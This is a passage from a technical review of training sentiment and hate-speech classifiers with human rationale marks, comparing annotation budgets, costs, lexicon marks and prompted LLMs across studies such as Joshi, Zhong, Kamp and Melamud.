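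The argument task is their only test on unfamiliar data. The marks raised BERT's F1 on new topics from 0.69 to about 0.79, close to the 0.81 it reached on familiar topics without them. On familiar topics, the marks added only 1%. The other three models did slightly worse on new topics with the marks than without them, although the intervals for these ratios include 1. Kamp and colleagues also cite Ferreira and colleagues' finding that such guidance doesn't necessarily help out of domain.

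Kamp and colleagues' largest ratio, 1.22, came from ModernBERT on a three-way hate-speech task. The marks raised ModernBERT's score from 0.499 to about 0.61, still below plain BERT's 0.660. Kamp and colleagues mostly used default training settings and acknowledge that more tuning would have produced better models. As with Cheng and colleagues' baseline, some of the benefit may disappear once the plain model is well trained.

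### Sufficiency does not predict the benefit

It would be useful to know before paying for annotation whether the marks will help. Kamp and colleagues examined an obvious candidate called sufficiency, which compares a plain classifier's confidence in the correct label with and without the unmarked words:

sufficiency = p(correct label | full text) − p(correct label | marked words only)

If the classifier gives the correct label a probability of 0.90 on the full text and 0.88 on the marked words alone, sufficiency is 0.02, and the marked words are nearly enough on their own. Kamp and colleagues expected lower sufficiency values to go with larger gains from training. Across the six datasets, the correlation for BERT was −0.49, which is in the expected direction but far from significant with only six points (p = 0.33). For the other models, it was weak or absent.

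For individual texts, the pattern was often reversed. BERT and GPT-Neo were right more often on the texts with the highest sufficiency values, where the marked words alone were least adequate. Kamp and colleagues conclude that sufficiency measures how the unmarked words interact with the marked ones and is a poor measure of how informative the marked words are.

Part of this result follows from the formula. With two labels, sufficiency can exceed 0.5 only if the classifier gives the correct label a probability above 0.5 on the full text, which means its prediction is right. Sufficiency can fall below −0.5 only if the prediction is wrong. Extreme values therefore partly reflect whether the classifier was right on the full text. Kamp and colleagues observed exactly these thresholds for BERT on the argument task.

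A value near zero is also ambiguous, because the marks may be excellent or the classifier may already use the marked words and have nothing left to learn from them. Like post-hoc accuracy, the second term depends on how well the classifier handles fragments.

In BERT and Pythia, sufficiency moved further from zero or became more variable after training, although it might be expected to move towards zero as the classifier learns to rely on the marked words. For now, to find out whether the correction improves accuracy, a developer has to mark a sample, train with it and test on data from the intended source.

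### A recent test on hate speech

The August 2026 paper *Training-Time Explainability for Multilingual Hate Speech Detection* uses the same kind of loss on a different task. Its classifiers separate harmful posts from harmless ones in two collections, HateXplain in English and BullySent in Hinglish, a mix of Hindi and English. The KL loss applies only to harmful posts. Each cell gives accuracy and F1.

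| Score trained | HateXplain | BullySent |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.78 / 0.82 | 0.84 / 0.83 |
| Gradient times input | 0.78 / 0.82 | 0.85 / 0.85 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.79 / 0.83 | 0.84 / 0.84 |
| LIME | 0.80 / 0.84 | 0.85 / 0.84 |
| Attention | 0.80 / 0.84 | 0.86 / 0.85 |

No score made the classifier less accurate, and attention again did at least as well as the rest. But gradient times input, the score that IEGA trains, left accuracy unchanged in English and raised it by only one point in Hinglish. The paper reports no spread over repeated runs, and rounding alone could make a tiny difference appear as a full point.

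It is also unclear whether the gains came from matching the marks. On HateXplain, training with LIME raised accuracy by two points, although the overlap between its top-scoring words and the human marks was only 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1. Gradient times input had an overlap of 0.21 but did not raise accuracy. The best weight for the extra loss was 5 on HateXplain and 0.05 on BullySent, so a weight that works on one collection may not work on another. The task also differs from sentiment classification, since a single slur can settle the label of a post, while the sentiment towards an aspect depends on which opinion belongs to it. All the test posts come from the same collections as the training posts, so out-of-domain accuracy is untested.

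### What a point or two is worth

Developers can now also get aspect-level sentiment by prompting a large language model, without any training. *Large-Scale Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis with Reasoning-Infused LLMs* (Liskowski and Jankowski, 2026) compares prompted and trained models on the standard 2014 laptop and restaurant reviews. These reviews include aspects without opinion words, so the results are not directly comparable with those of Cheng and colleagues.

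| Model | Use | Laptop accuracy (%) | Restaurant accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | prompted | 83.36 | 87.19 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | prompted | 83.36 | 87.90 |
| Llama 3.1, 405 billion parameters | prompted | 82.41 | 89.87 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | prompted | 73.22 | 81.09 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | fine-tuned | 87.16 | 91.76 |
| ModernBERT-large, 395 million parameters | fine-tuned | 83.83 | 88.35 |

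The large prompted models from 2024 perform about as well as a fine-tuned classifier roughly a thousandth the size of the largest one. The comparison somewhat disadvantages the prompted models, because they had to choose among five labels, including "mixed" and "unknown", while the fine-tuned models in the table had only the usual three.

Smaller prompted models do worse. In *Single-Pass, Depth-Selective Reading for Multi-Aspect Sentiment Analysis*, Xia, Pan and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3 8B, Qwen3-8B and GPT-3.5 five worked examples each, and the models scored 65% to 68% on laptop reviews and 79% to 83% on restaurant reviews. *Enhancing Sentiment Classification and Irony Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) tested prompts with GPT and Gemini models, which scored 81% to 85% on the 2014 data. Results were weakest on the neutral label, where GPT's F1 was 0.56 with a basic prompt and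 0.65 with a few examples.

Fine-tuning outperforms prompting more clearly on harder versions of the task. Šmíd, Přibáň and Král (2025), in *LLaMA-Based Models for Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis*, found that fine-tuned open models beat the previous best results when the task also included finding the aspects or opinion words, while the same kind of model performed poorly with prompts alone. *Do we still need Human Annotators?* (2025) draws a similar conclusion from earlier studies. In a 2026 competition that asks for numerical sentiment scores, the fine-tuned system in *The Classics at SemEval-2026 Task 3* (2026) had a typical error of 1.33 on laptop reviews, compared with 2.18 for a prompted Kimi-K2 Thinking.

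*A Controlled Synthetic Benchmark for Educational Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026) tests the newest models in these comparisons. On synthetic reviews about education, gpt-5.2 got the sentiment right for 72% to 73% of the aspects it had correctly identified, while gpt-5.4 and three models from other companies got it right for 63% to 66%. This task is different and harder, so the lower figures don't mean the newer models are worse. None of these studies includes the strongest models of late 2026, so prompting may have caught up since.

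A gain of one or two points on familiar reviews is not a strong reason to pay for rationales. Fine-tuning the 8-billion-parameter model instead of ModernBERT-large gained more than three points on both datasets. Xia and colleagues kept the same underlying RoBERTa model and gained 3.6 to 5.5 points by changing how the classifier combines information from different layers, though their plain model was rather weak. The choice of prompt and test items can also matter more than one or two points. Cheng and colleagues measured above 90% for GPT-3.5 on the 2015 and 2016 restaurant reviews, while Xia and colleagues measured 78% and 81%.

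Such small gains are also hard to measure. On 500 test items, an accuracy of 85% has a standard error of about 1.6 points, although comparing two classifiers on the same items reduces the noise. Some of the remaining errors may also be due to incorrect labels. Liskowski and Jankowski found that annotators often confuse neutral opinions with weakly positive or negative ones.

A gain of several points on reviews from a new source would be more useful, especially for someone who needs a small, cheap classifier. But a prompted model may also do well there, because it has not been fine-tuned on one collection of reviews and so has less opportunity to learn patterns specific to that collection. The missing experiment would compare a corrected classifier with a current prompted model on reviews from a source that neither has trained on.

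## How many annotated examples are enough?

Joshi and colleagues improved accuracy on new sources using marks on every training sentence. At the speed of the annotators they timed, marking all of SST's roughly 6,900 training sentences would take more than 200 hours, so it matters how well a smaller set of annotations works. About a hundred rationales can be enough to correct badly misplaced attention weights. Accuracy improves more slowly, and the gain depends heavily on how many labels the classifier already has.

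### A hundred rationales

*Fine-grained Sentiment Analysis with Faithful Attention* (Zhong, Shao and McKeown, 2019) tests small numbers of annotated examples on a task close to aspect-based sentiment. The classifier receives a sentence and two parties in it, and outputs the sentiment of the first party towards the second. In "I respect my collaborator", the rationale is "respect". The experiments use two datasets, MPQA, which contains positive, negative and neutral attitudes, and GFBF ("good for, bad for"), which contains sentences in which one person or event helps or harms another.

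The classifier is an LSTM whose output layer receives only the attention-weighted average of the word vectors. Zhong and colleagues trained the attention weights with the same kind of KL loss that *Evaluating Explanations* later applied to BERT. Training with this loss on all the rationales raised performance by 5 to 8 points, depending on the collection and on whether the classifier also had to recognise pairs with no relation.

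To simulate having few rationales, Zhong and colleagues kept every label but used the rationales of only a random fraction γ of the related pairs. They set the attention loss to zero for the other related pairs and divided it by γ for the sampled ones. On average, this keeps the total attention loss the same however many rationales are used. GFBF has about 750 rationales in each training set, so with 100 of them γ is 0.13 and the attention loss for each sampled pair is multiplied by 7.5.

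Without the scaling, using a tenth of the rationales would make the overall correction a tenth as strong. IEGA has this problem because its weight stays at 0.01 whatever the budget. Its first 10% of marks brought roughly half of the gain in post-hoc accuracy, and might have brought more with a larger weight. However, the scaling also magnifies annotation errors, since a badly marked sentence counts 7.5 times as much.

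Zhong and colleagues found that a hundred rationales, or 4% of those in MPQA and 13% of those in GFBF, raised F1 by about 2.5 points. That is about half the gain from the full set of rationales, which raised F1 by about 5 points. They report F1 only for the tasks that include unrelated pairs.

The attention weights improved much faster than F1. For GFBF, Zhong and colleagues ranked the words in each sentence by attention and counted how many a person would have to inspect to reach the marked word. They also added up the attention on the words ranked above it.

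| Rationales used | Words to inspect | Attention on higher-ranked words |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.00 | 0.80 |
| 100 | 1.73 | 0.13 |
| All | 1.55 | 0.11 |

Random weights would give about 0.5 in the last column, so the untrained attention was worse than random. In "Socialized medicine will hurt Medicare and is too expensive", it fell on the target instead of on "hurt". A hundred rationales gave 97% of the possible improvement in the number of words to inspect. The attention improved with fewer rationales than the F1 score did, probably because the loss trains attention directly and affects the label only indirectly.

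Zhong and colleagues also checked whether attention identified the word the classifier relied on most, defined as the one whose removal lowered its confidence the most. For correct predictions on GFBF, the number of words to inspect to find it fell from 8.46 to 2.06 with 100 rationales and 2.02 with all of them. For wrong predictions, it fell from 8.71 to 3.24 with 100 rationales and 2.68 with all of them. On MPQA, where the rationales are longer, attention failed this test even after training on all of them.

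GFBF may therefore be an easy case, because its rationales average fewer than two words. Opinion phrases in restaurant and laptop reviews are similarly short, so a hundred marks might help a lot there too. But the LSTM lacked BERT's general training in English, so it may have had more to learn from the marks.

In a separate experiment, Zhong and colleagues trained a classifier on only 200 examples, all with rationales. It did worse than a classifier trained on every labelled example, of which 50 had rationales on GFBF and 100 on MPQA. The second classifier had thousands more labels, so the comparison does not hold annotation effort equal. But it suggests that a developer with a large labelled dataset should train on all of it and add rationales to a small part, instead of training only on that part.

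### An uneven budget curve

Joshi and colleagues tried marking 5%, 15% and 50% of the SST training sentences (about 350, 1,040 and 3,460). They used gradient times input with the absolute-error loss. The table compares choosing sentences at random with choosing those in which the plain classifier's saliency was most diffuse.

| Marked sentences | SST | Amazon | Yelp | Long film reviews | Contrast consistency |
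|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.22 | 90.72 | 92.07 | 89.83 ± 6.79 | 73.90 |
| 5%, random | 94.36 | 91.57 | 93.36 | 92.39 ± 2.50 | 76.05 |
| 15%, random | 94.46 | 90.06 | 90.81 | 86.22 ± 2.94 | 76.18 |
| 50%, random | 93.47 | 90.28 | 91.85 | 89.78 ± 5.68 | 72.56 |
| 5%, diffuse | 93.92 | 92.42 | 94.28 | 96.50 ± 1.50 | 81.56 |
| 15%, diffuse | 94.25 | 91.15 | 94.00 | 95.33 ± 1.26 | 80.87 |
| 50%, diffuse | 93.17 | 90.60 | 92.72 | 93.50 ± 0.87 | 77.05 |
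| 100% | 94.11 | 92.02 | 94.55 | 95.50 ± 1.32 | 81.48 |

When the examples are chosen at random, accuracy on long film reviews rises above the plain classifier's with 5% of the annotations (350), falls below it with 15% (1,040), and is highest with all 6,900. It is unclear why 15% would hurt accuracy when both 5% and 100% improve it.

Chance is a plausible explanation. Each non-random row averages three seeds, and the random rows use three randomly drawn subsets. Treating each row as three runs, Welch's t-test gives a p-value of about 0.05 for the drop between 5% and 15%. That would be weak evidence even for a single planned comparison, and dozens are possible here. The averages are also consistent with a test set of only 200 long reviews, where one review changes accuracy by half a point. Accuracy on Amazon and Yelp also dips at 15%, but those figures come from the same classifiers, so they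 aren't independent evidence.

How Joshi and colleagues built their training batches may also have distorted the curve. They required at least a third of each batch to be marked sentences so that the correction loss would have an effect at small budgets. If one pass through the data has the usual number of batches, each marked sentence appears about seven times per pass at the 5% budget and about twice at 15%. The rule makes little difference at 50%. The classification loss also applies to the repeated sentences, so the budgets differ in both the number of marks and which sentences the classifier sees most often.

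So the curve doesn't show that 5% is better than 15%, or that annotating only some of the examples, chosen at random, helps at all. It doesn't rule out a steady improvement either, since one or two bad runs could have produced the dip.

Joshi and colleagues also tested choosing sentences by diffuse saliency. They first trained a plain classifier and computed its saliency scores. For each sentence, they averaged the highest scores, then selected the sentences with the lowest averages. No word in these sentences has an especially high score, so an annotator's mark is more likely to add new information. This method needs one more training run but no extra annotation.

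It beat random choice at all three budgets on Amazon, Yelp, long film reviews and contrast consistency. With 5% of the marks, it did about as well as with the full budget. If this holds up, it would greatly reduce the annotation needed, but there are reasons to doubt it. The 6.7-point gain over the plain classifier on long film reviews has a one-sided p-value of about 0.1, mostly because the plain classifier's results varied so much. Accuracy also falls as the budget grows from 5% to 50%, then recovers at 100%, which is no easier to explain than the random curve.

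Joshi and colleagues tried three other ways of choosing which sentences to mark. Marking those with the most concentrated saliency gave 92.0% to 93.7% on long film reviews. Marking those where the classifier was most confident of the correct label gave about 91% at every budget. Marking those where it was least confident did badly at the larger budgets, giving 83.7% at 15% and 76.7% at 50%, with spreads of 14 and 19 points. At 50%, it also lowered accuracy on SST itself to 87.1%. These low-confidence sentences may be ambiguous or wrongly labelled, which would make their rationales hard to learn from.

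On the templated tweets about flights, only the full budget of marks improved the average result, and partial budgets made some individual tests clearly worse. One of these tests used tweets that switch from positive to negative and contain distracting text. The full budget had barely changed the error rate there, but random partial budgets raised it from 32% to between 48% and 51%. A developer who relied on the 5% result from long film reviews would miss this.

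### What a mark costs

Time spent marking rationales could instead be spent labelling new sentences. To compare the two tasks, Joshi and colleagues had crowd workers annotate the same 200 SST sentences in three ways. On average, labelling a sentence took 141 seconds, marking a rationale when the label was known took 110, and doing both took 263.

Giving both a label and a reason therefore took slightly longer than the two tasks done separately. These timings show no saving from having just read the sentence and chosen its label before looking for the reason. The ratio of 263 to 141 is close to the doubling that Zaidan and colleagues found for whole film reviews.

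The absolute times are less trustworthy. Two minutes is a long time to label a single sentence. At the reported pay of 25 cents per label, annotators would earn about $6.40 an hour, although Joshi and colleagues report paying at least $16. The timings may include idle time or the combined work of the three people who handled each sentence.

They used these timings to calculate how many annotations could be made in a given time. Starting from 1,000 labelled SST sentences, they added rationales to those sentences, new sentences with labels only, or new sentences with both labels and rationales. They conclude that spending 30 minutes on rationales for the existing sentences gives about the same average accuracy on new sources as spending 24 hours on either alternative. By their timings, 16 rationales therefore give about the same accuracy as 615 new labels.

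The contrast sets and the SST validation data give a different picture:

| Extra time | Annotation added | Number | SST validation accuracy | Contrast consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0 | 91.00 | 71.84 ± 6.82 |
| 30 minutes | Rationales | 16 | 91.23 | 72.15 ± 4.38 |
| 24 hours | Rationales | 783 | 91.24 | 73.39 ± 5.42 |
| 24 hours | Labels | 615 | 92.42 | 71.56 ± 8.78 |
| 24 hours | Both | 328 | 91.97 | 70.67 ± 11.90 |
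| 48 hours | Rationales | 1,556 | 91.24 | 73.39 ± 5.42 |
| 48 hours | Labels | 1,229 | 92.70 | 77.12 ± 1.54 |
| 48 hours | Both | 657 | 92.37 | 78.74 ± 1.08 |

On the contrast sets, 30 minutes spent annotating rationales matches 24 hours spent labelling, but neither is clearly better than adding nothing. On familiar data, the 24 hours of labelling raised accuracy by 1.4 points, while the 16 rationales raised it by 0.2. The claim that they are equivalent therefore depends on the tests on Amazon, Yelp and long film reviews, whose results Joshi and colleagues show only in a chart.

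The rows for 24 and 48 hours of rationales are identical, down to the standard deviations. The 48-hour row is also impossible, because it would require 1,556 rationales and there were only 1,000 sentences to mark. At 110 seconds each, the annotators would have run out of sentences after about 31 hours. The experiment therefore has no separate result for 48 hours, and the apparent levelling-off after 24 hours is not evidence of a real plateau.

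The results for the templated tests appear to contain another copying error. The numbers for 30 minutes of labelling repeat those for the classifier that Joshi and colleagues had trained on all of SST with every rationale. They report that 30 minutes was by far the best labelling time on these tests, but that finding seems to come from the repeated numbers.

The most useful comparison is between the two bottom rows, which each represent 48 hours of work. Training on 657 sentences with labels and rationales did about as well on the contrast sets as training on 1,229 sentences with labels alone. Three runs are too few to tell whether the 1.6-point difference is real. If the timings are right, adding rationales was about as useful as spending the same time labelling more sentences.

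### When labels are scarce

Marks seem more worthwhile when there are only a few dozen or a few hundred labelled texts. In *Combining Unsupervised Pre-training and Annotator Rationales to Improve Low-shot Text Classification*, Melamud, Bornea and Barker (2019) trained classifiers on 2 to 400 of the film reviews that Zaidan and colleagues had marked. Every training review was marked, so the number of annotated examples is the total number of training texts. They repeated each experiment 30 times with different random samples, so their averages are much steadier than those in ER-Test.

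One of their methods uses BERT to process a review sentence by sentence, with a second output that predicts which words a person would mark. The average predicted probability for a sentence determines how much that sentence counts towards the label, so the predicted marks affect the classification directly, unlike those from the word-marking outputs described earlier.

The other method is much simpler and represents a review as a weighted average of its word embeddings. A word gets more weight the closer its embedding is to the average embedding of the positive or the negative rationales. The classifier then checks whether the review is closer to the average positive or the average negative training review. If annotators have marked "good", the method can also give a high weight to "best", even if "best" never appeared in the training reviews.

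The table gives the accuracy of both methods, with and without marks. Guessing would score 50%.

| Training reviews | BERT, labels only | BERT, with marks | Word average, labels only | Word average, with marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 52.9 | 52.3 | 58.5 | 68.2 |
| 20 | 58.5 | 58.4 | 62.5 | 75.9 |
| 60 | 70.7 | 81.6 | 70.2 | 80.9 |
| 200 | 83.8 | 90.9 | 71.3 | 82.5 |
| 400 | 86.2 | 92.2 | 71.8 | 82.6 |

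With 20 reviews, the word annotations did not help BERT, which had barely learned the task, but they added 13 points to the word-averaging model. BERT gained 11 points with 60 reviews and 6 points with 400. A developer with 20 texts would therefore do better to switch models before trying to correct BERT.

If marking doubles the annotation time, 200 marked reviews take about as long as 400 labelled ones. BERT reached 90.9% with the marked reviews and 86.2% with the labelled ones, so marking was clearly worth the extra time. The same was true of a collection of aviation safety reports, on which Melamud and colleagues did no tuning. BERT scored 78.3% with 200 marked reports and 72.8% with 380 labelled ones.

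Later work reduced the number further. Wang, Sharma and Bilgic (2022), in *Ranking-Constrained Learning with Rationales for Text Classification*, returned to the idea behind Zaidan and colleagues' edited copies. For each marked review, they made one version without the sentences that contain rationales and another with only those sentences. Their loss trains BERT to be more confident of the correct label for both the full review and the rationale sentences than for the version without rationales. Each comparison adds log(1 + exp(−(μ − μ′))) to the loss, where μ is the correct label's score on the full review or the rationale sentences, and μ′ is its score on the version without rationales.

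This classifier reached 80% accuracy with 23 marked film reviews. BERT needed 73 reviews without marks to do the same, and the best competing method with marks needed 63. At twice the annotation time per review, 23 marked reviews take about as long as 46 labelled ones, roughly a third less time than 73 would take. The gain is well below an earlier estimate that Wang and colleagues cite, in which one marked document could be worth as many as 20 labelled ones.

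The figure of 23 also excludes the 600 additional labelled reviews that Wang and colleagues used at every step to choose the loss weights and the best training epoch. They tuned the competing methods in the same way, so the comparison is fair, but a developer with only 23 reviews couldn't tune the classifier this way and might get a worse one.

Neither experiment tests gradient correction, and both use much longer texts than aspect-based classification does. The film reviews in Melamud and colleagues' data average 737 words, of which the rationales cover about 8%. Marking the relevant words probably helps a classifier more in reviews this long than in a 20-word sentence about restaurant service.

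### When labels are plentiful

When a classifier already has many labelled examples, human marks can improve the highlighted words without making the classifier more accurate. Pruthi, Dhingra and colleagues (2020), in *Weakly- and Semi-supervised Evidence Extraction*, trained BERT on 25,000 labelled film reviews and up to 1,200 marked ones. They aimed to show people passages that would let them verify a label, whether or not the classifier had relied on those passages.

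Selecting the highest-attention words, without training on human marks, gave an F1 of 27.7 out of 100 against those marks. Training with an attention loss on all 1,200 marked reviews raised this to 43.1. A separate marking output that shares BERT with the classifier and also receives the predicted label reached 46.3. With fewer than 100 marked reviews, the attention loss worked best, which Pruthi and colleagues think is because it adds no new parameters to train. With more than that, the separate output was better.

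Accuracy stayed between 93.1% and 93.3% with all of these methods. In *Evaluating Explanations*, an attention loss had raised BERT's accuracy on film reviews by 6 points, but that classifier had only 600 training reviews. With 25,000 labels, BERT had probably already learned most of what the marks could add about sentiment. The marks still taught it which passages people would choose as evidence, which the labels do not specify.

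The largest direct comparison of marks and labels comes from medicine. In *Can Human Clinical Rationales Improve the Performance and Explainability of Clinical Text*, Metzner, Gao and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers to identify which of 69 sites in the body a cancer began in. They started with 87,252 labelled pathology reports and added either 96,679 rationales from those reports or 96,679 new labelled reports. They tested two versions of a language model for long medical texts, one of which had an extra attention mechanism for phrases.

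| Training data | Accuracy, basic model | Macro-F1, basic model | Accuracy, with phrase attention | Macro-F1, with phrase attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reports | 0.885 | 0.567 | 0.900 | 0.597 |
| Reports and rationales | 0.888 | 0.571 | 0.904 | 0.617 |
| Reports and more reports | 0.903 | 0.611 | 0.908 | 0.625 |

More reports gave better results on every measure, although the margin was small for the model with phrase attention. Small numbers of rationales had erratic effects. When Metzner and colleagues added 100, 500 or 1,000 rationales for ten common cancer sites, the basic model's F1 for thyroid cancer rose from 0 to 0.226, 0.222 and 0.089 respectively. The other model's F1 went from 0.307 to 0.180, 0.313 and 0.152. Overall performance generally fell.

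Metzner and colleagues recommend labelling more reports if accuracy is the goal. That is probably good advice for a developer who already has tens of thousands of labels, but their comparison puts rationales at an unnecessary disadvantage. They added each rationale as a separate training text. The rationales average 14 words and the reports nearly 600, so the classifier had to learn from fragments unlike the reports it would later classify. In preliminary tests, though, they got even worse results when they used the rationales to guide attention or as labels for individual words.

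The comparison also matches the number of annotations but not the time spent on them. Labelling a new report means reading several pages of medical text, while highlighting the phrase that supports a diagnosis may take only a moment for someone who has just corrected that diagnosis. Metzner and colleagues did not time either task, so we can't tell from their results which task improves accuracy more per hour.

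## Which words should be marked, and can a word list or a language model mark them?

A hundred rationales were enough to correct the attention weights on GFBF, but on MPQA even the full set of about 2,500 did not make the weights highlight the words the classifier relied on. Zhong and colleagues suspect the difference comes from the marks, which average fewer than two words in GFBF and more than four in MPQA.

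### Short marks and long marks

After the classifier was trained on all the MPQA rationales, a person checking a sentence's words from most to least attention would have to inspect about 17 to find the one whose removal most lowered the classifier's confidence. For GFBF, the number was about 2. With MPQA, the words ranked above the most influential one held 69% of the attention, compared with about 50% expected from random weights.

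Training on MPQA's long marks made attention more plausible to people but left it unfaithful. Zhong and colleagues showed crowd workers attention maps from versions of the model with and without this training, using cases that both had labelled correctly. In about 700 judgements, the workers preferred the trained version's map 34.7% of the time and the untrained version's 18.0%; the rest were ties. The workers were lenient, since they also accepted 87.9% of the untrained version's maps as sensible.

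Zhong and colleagues' explanation is that long marks contain redundant words. One MPQA sentence describes China's "dissatisfaction over" the Taiwan issue, and the annotators marked both words. The attention loss sets an equal target for each marked word, so the target for "over" is half the attention even if the classifier ignores it. Zhong and colleagues recommend marking only the smallest set of words that determines the sentiment, such as "hurt" instead of "will hurt".

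This is plausible, but they did not test it by shortening the MPQA marks, and the two datasets differ in other ways. In another MPQA rationale, "rubbed their palms at length", no single word carries the attitude. Removing any one of those words may barely change the classifier's confidence, so the "most influential word" could be almost anywhere in the sentence. The same problem arises with "leaves much to be desired", and a shorter mark wouldn't fix it in either case.

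IEGA should tolerate redundant marks better than this KL attention loss does. A classifier can put all its saliency on "dissatisfaction" and still minimise IEGA's loss, whereas the KL loss would be infinite for the same saliency map.

### Missing words and extra words

In *What to Learn, and How*, Carton, Kanoria and Tan (2021) studied which human marks help a model. They used three datasets in which BERT judges a statement against a text, none of them about sentiment. On MultiRC, a reading comprehension dataset, BERT's accuracy rose from 68% with the full text to 74% with only the marked words.

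They then deliberately introduced errors into the marks. The advantage on MultiRC disappeared once they had dropped about 40% of the marked words at random, while adding the same number of irrelevant words did much less harm. On the other two datasets, BERT needed more than 90% of the marked words.

Carton and colleagues' result need not contradict the advice to mark as little as possible, because they hid the unmarked words. A missing mark therefore removed information that BERT could not recover, while an extra mark only added some context. A correction loss leaves the whole sentence visible, and an extra mark pulls saliency towards the wrong word. In the event-detection experiments in *Exploring Distantly-Labeled Rationales in Neural Network Models*, adding fewer than 10% random extra marks made training with a squared-error loss worse than no correction. For opinion words, a reasonable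 rule is to leave words like "will" and "over" unmarked but mark any word whose removal would change the opinion, such as the "not" in "not good".

Carton and colleagues also tried four changes to a classifier in which one BERT selects words and a second BERT predicts the answer from them. The table gives the estimated effect of each change on accuracy, in points, from a regression over all the versions they trained. The task in FEVER is to check facts, and the task in E-SNLI is to decide whether one sentence follows from another. An asterisk marks a statistically significant effect.

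| Change | MultiRC | FEVER | E-SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalise missed marks more than extra words | +1.7* | +0.7* | +0.5 |
| Select whole sentences | +1.5* | +0.1 | not tested |
| Tag the selected words instead of hiding the rest | +1.2* | +0.6* | −1.0* |
| Ignore rationales that don't lead BERT to the right answer | +0.4 | −0.6* | −3.2* |

The best combination raised accuracy over ordinary BERT by 3.1 points on MultiRC, 1.3 on FEVER and 0.4 on E-SNLI, though the E-SNLI gain was not significant. Selecting whole sentences does not help when the input is a single review sentence, but the first change could also work for sentiment classification.

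It is surprising that the last change failed, because 26% of the MultiRC rationales did not lead BERT to the right answer on their own, and training on those seems pointless. Carton and colleagues suggest that ignoring them left too little training data. Metzner and colleagues also got inconsistent results when they selected clinical rationales by sufficiency. This fits Kamp and colleagues' finding that sufficiency doesn't predict how much a model gains from the marks. A developer can't yet rely on sufficiency to filter out bad rationales.

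### When annotators disagree

Even careful annotators mark different words. *Disagreeing Rationales* reports agreement of 0.49 on rationales in an English hate-speech dataset and 0.62 in a Portuguese one, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A developer must combine such marks into one training target. Suppose that in "food was fresh and superb", one person marks "superb", another marks "fresh" and "superb", and a third marks "fresh and superb". Here are three ways to combine their marks, with each column scaled to add up to 1.

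| Word | Marked by | Majority | Anyone | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| food | 0 of 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| was | 0 of 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| fresh | 2 of 3 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| and | 1 of 3 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| superb | 3 of 3 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.50 |

The average gives "superb" more weight than "fresh" without asking anyone to rate the words. It suits a loss that matches saliency to a target, such as KL divergence. With IEGA's loss, fractional marks would make the loss lowest when the classifier puts all its saliency on "superb", the word with the highest mark.

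*Disagreeing Rationales* compared such targets for training attention. With one of its two methods, words marked by a majority of annotators gave an accuracy of 69.6% in English and 90.4% in Portuguese. Words marked by any annotator gave 67.4% and 89.7%, and averaged marks gave 68.4% to 68.7% and 89.6% to 90.9%, depending on the loss. The averaged versions also used averaged labels, so the marks alone may not explain how their results differ from the others. Each figure comes from a single random seed, and most of these gaps are small enough to be noise. Randomly sampled words gave 65.9% in English but matched the majority marks in Portuguese, at 90.4%, so the choice of words seems to have made little difference to accuracy, at least in Portuguese.

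Better instructions can reduce the disagreement. In *X-MuTeST*, Rehman, Kasu and colleagues (2026) had three annotators per language mark hate speech in Hindi, Telugu and English. Agreement was 61% to 80% at first, and rose to 81% to 85% when the annotators marked the data again after further guidance sessions. Some of that improvement may only be because they had learned the same convention. For reviews, a convention is enough to settle whether to mark "very" in "very good", but it would be a mistake to use one to hide a real disagreement about whether "cheap" is praise.

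### Marks from a word list

A sentiment lexicon is a list of words that usually express a positive or negative opinion. A program can mark the listed words in a sentence, which takes almost no effort once the list exists. Joshi and colleagues did this with two public lexicons, AFINN and SenticNet. The table compares the result with sentence-level marks, using gradient times input and the absolute-error loss.

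| Test | Plain | Sentence-level marks | Lexicon marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST (same source) | 94.22 | 94.11 | 94.53 |
| Amazon | 90.72 | 92.02 | 92.02 |
| Yelp | 92.07 | 94.55 | 94.10 |
| Long film reviews | 89.83 | 95.50 | 95.83 |
| Contrast consistency | 73.90 | 81.48 | 83.47 |

The lexicon did as well as the sentence-level marks on new sources. Its lead on long film reviews is negligible, about two more correct predictions over three runs if the test set has 200 reviews. Its lead in contrast consistency is larger, but the same figure and standard deviation also appear for a classifier with trained attention, so the figure may be a copying error.

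Joshi and colleagues suggest that a lexicon contains general knowledge about sentiment, while the sentence-level marks are partly specific to SST. The SST marks are also an easy standard to match because they cover almost half the words. The lexicon was not compared with marks from someone who picked out only the one or two words that mattered.

The lexicon did worse on the templated tweets about flights. With sentence-level marks, gradient times input combined with absolute error made fewer mistakes on average than the plain classifier. With lexicon marks, this combination lost its advantage, and only trained attention with absolute error still beat the plain classifier. Joshi and colleagues suspect that relying on a general list makes it harder to learn cases that need knowledge of the particular dataset.

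*Exploring Distantly-Labeled Rationales in Neural Network Models* argues that word-list marks are incomplete and give every marked word equal importance. One film review begins "Painful to watch, but" and goes on to praise "accomplished and riveting" performances. The list marks "painful" and "riveting". An expert gave "riveting" an importance of 0.9 and "painful" only 0.1, and also marked "but", "rewarded" and "accomplished".

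That list was very short because it contained only the words with the most extreme ratings in SST. It marked an average of 0.85 words per sentence and none in 43% of the training sentences. With so many useful words unmarked, a squared-error loss raised the accuracy of a small convolutional network only from 84.7% to 85.1%. The order loss, which lets unmarked words keep some of their saliency, raised it to 86.2%.

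### The wrong aspect

The models in all these experiments predict one overall sentiment. A word list has a more serious fault when the task is to predict the sentiment towards one aspect, because it doesn't show which opinion belongs to which aspect. *Less is More* (Choi, Park and colleagues, 2020) gives the example "this place is small and crowded but the service is quick". If the aspect is the service, the label is positive and the only opinion word about it is "quick".

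Suppose "crowded" has 30% of the saliency, "quick" has 40%, and the other words have the remaining 30% between them. The scores add up to 1. If A is the marked words' total share, IEGA pushes a marked word's score up by 1 − A and an unmarked word's score down by A, as shown earlier. The table shows these pushes for three sets of marks.

| Words marked | A | Push on "crowded" | Push on "quick" |
|---|---|---|---|
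| "quick" (correct) | 0.40 | −0.40 | +0.60 |
| "crowded" and "quick" | 0.70 | +0.30 | +0.30 |
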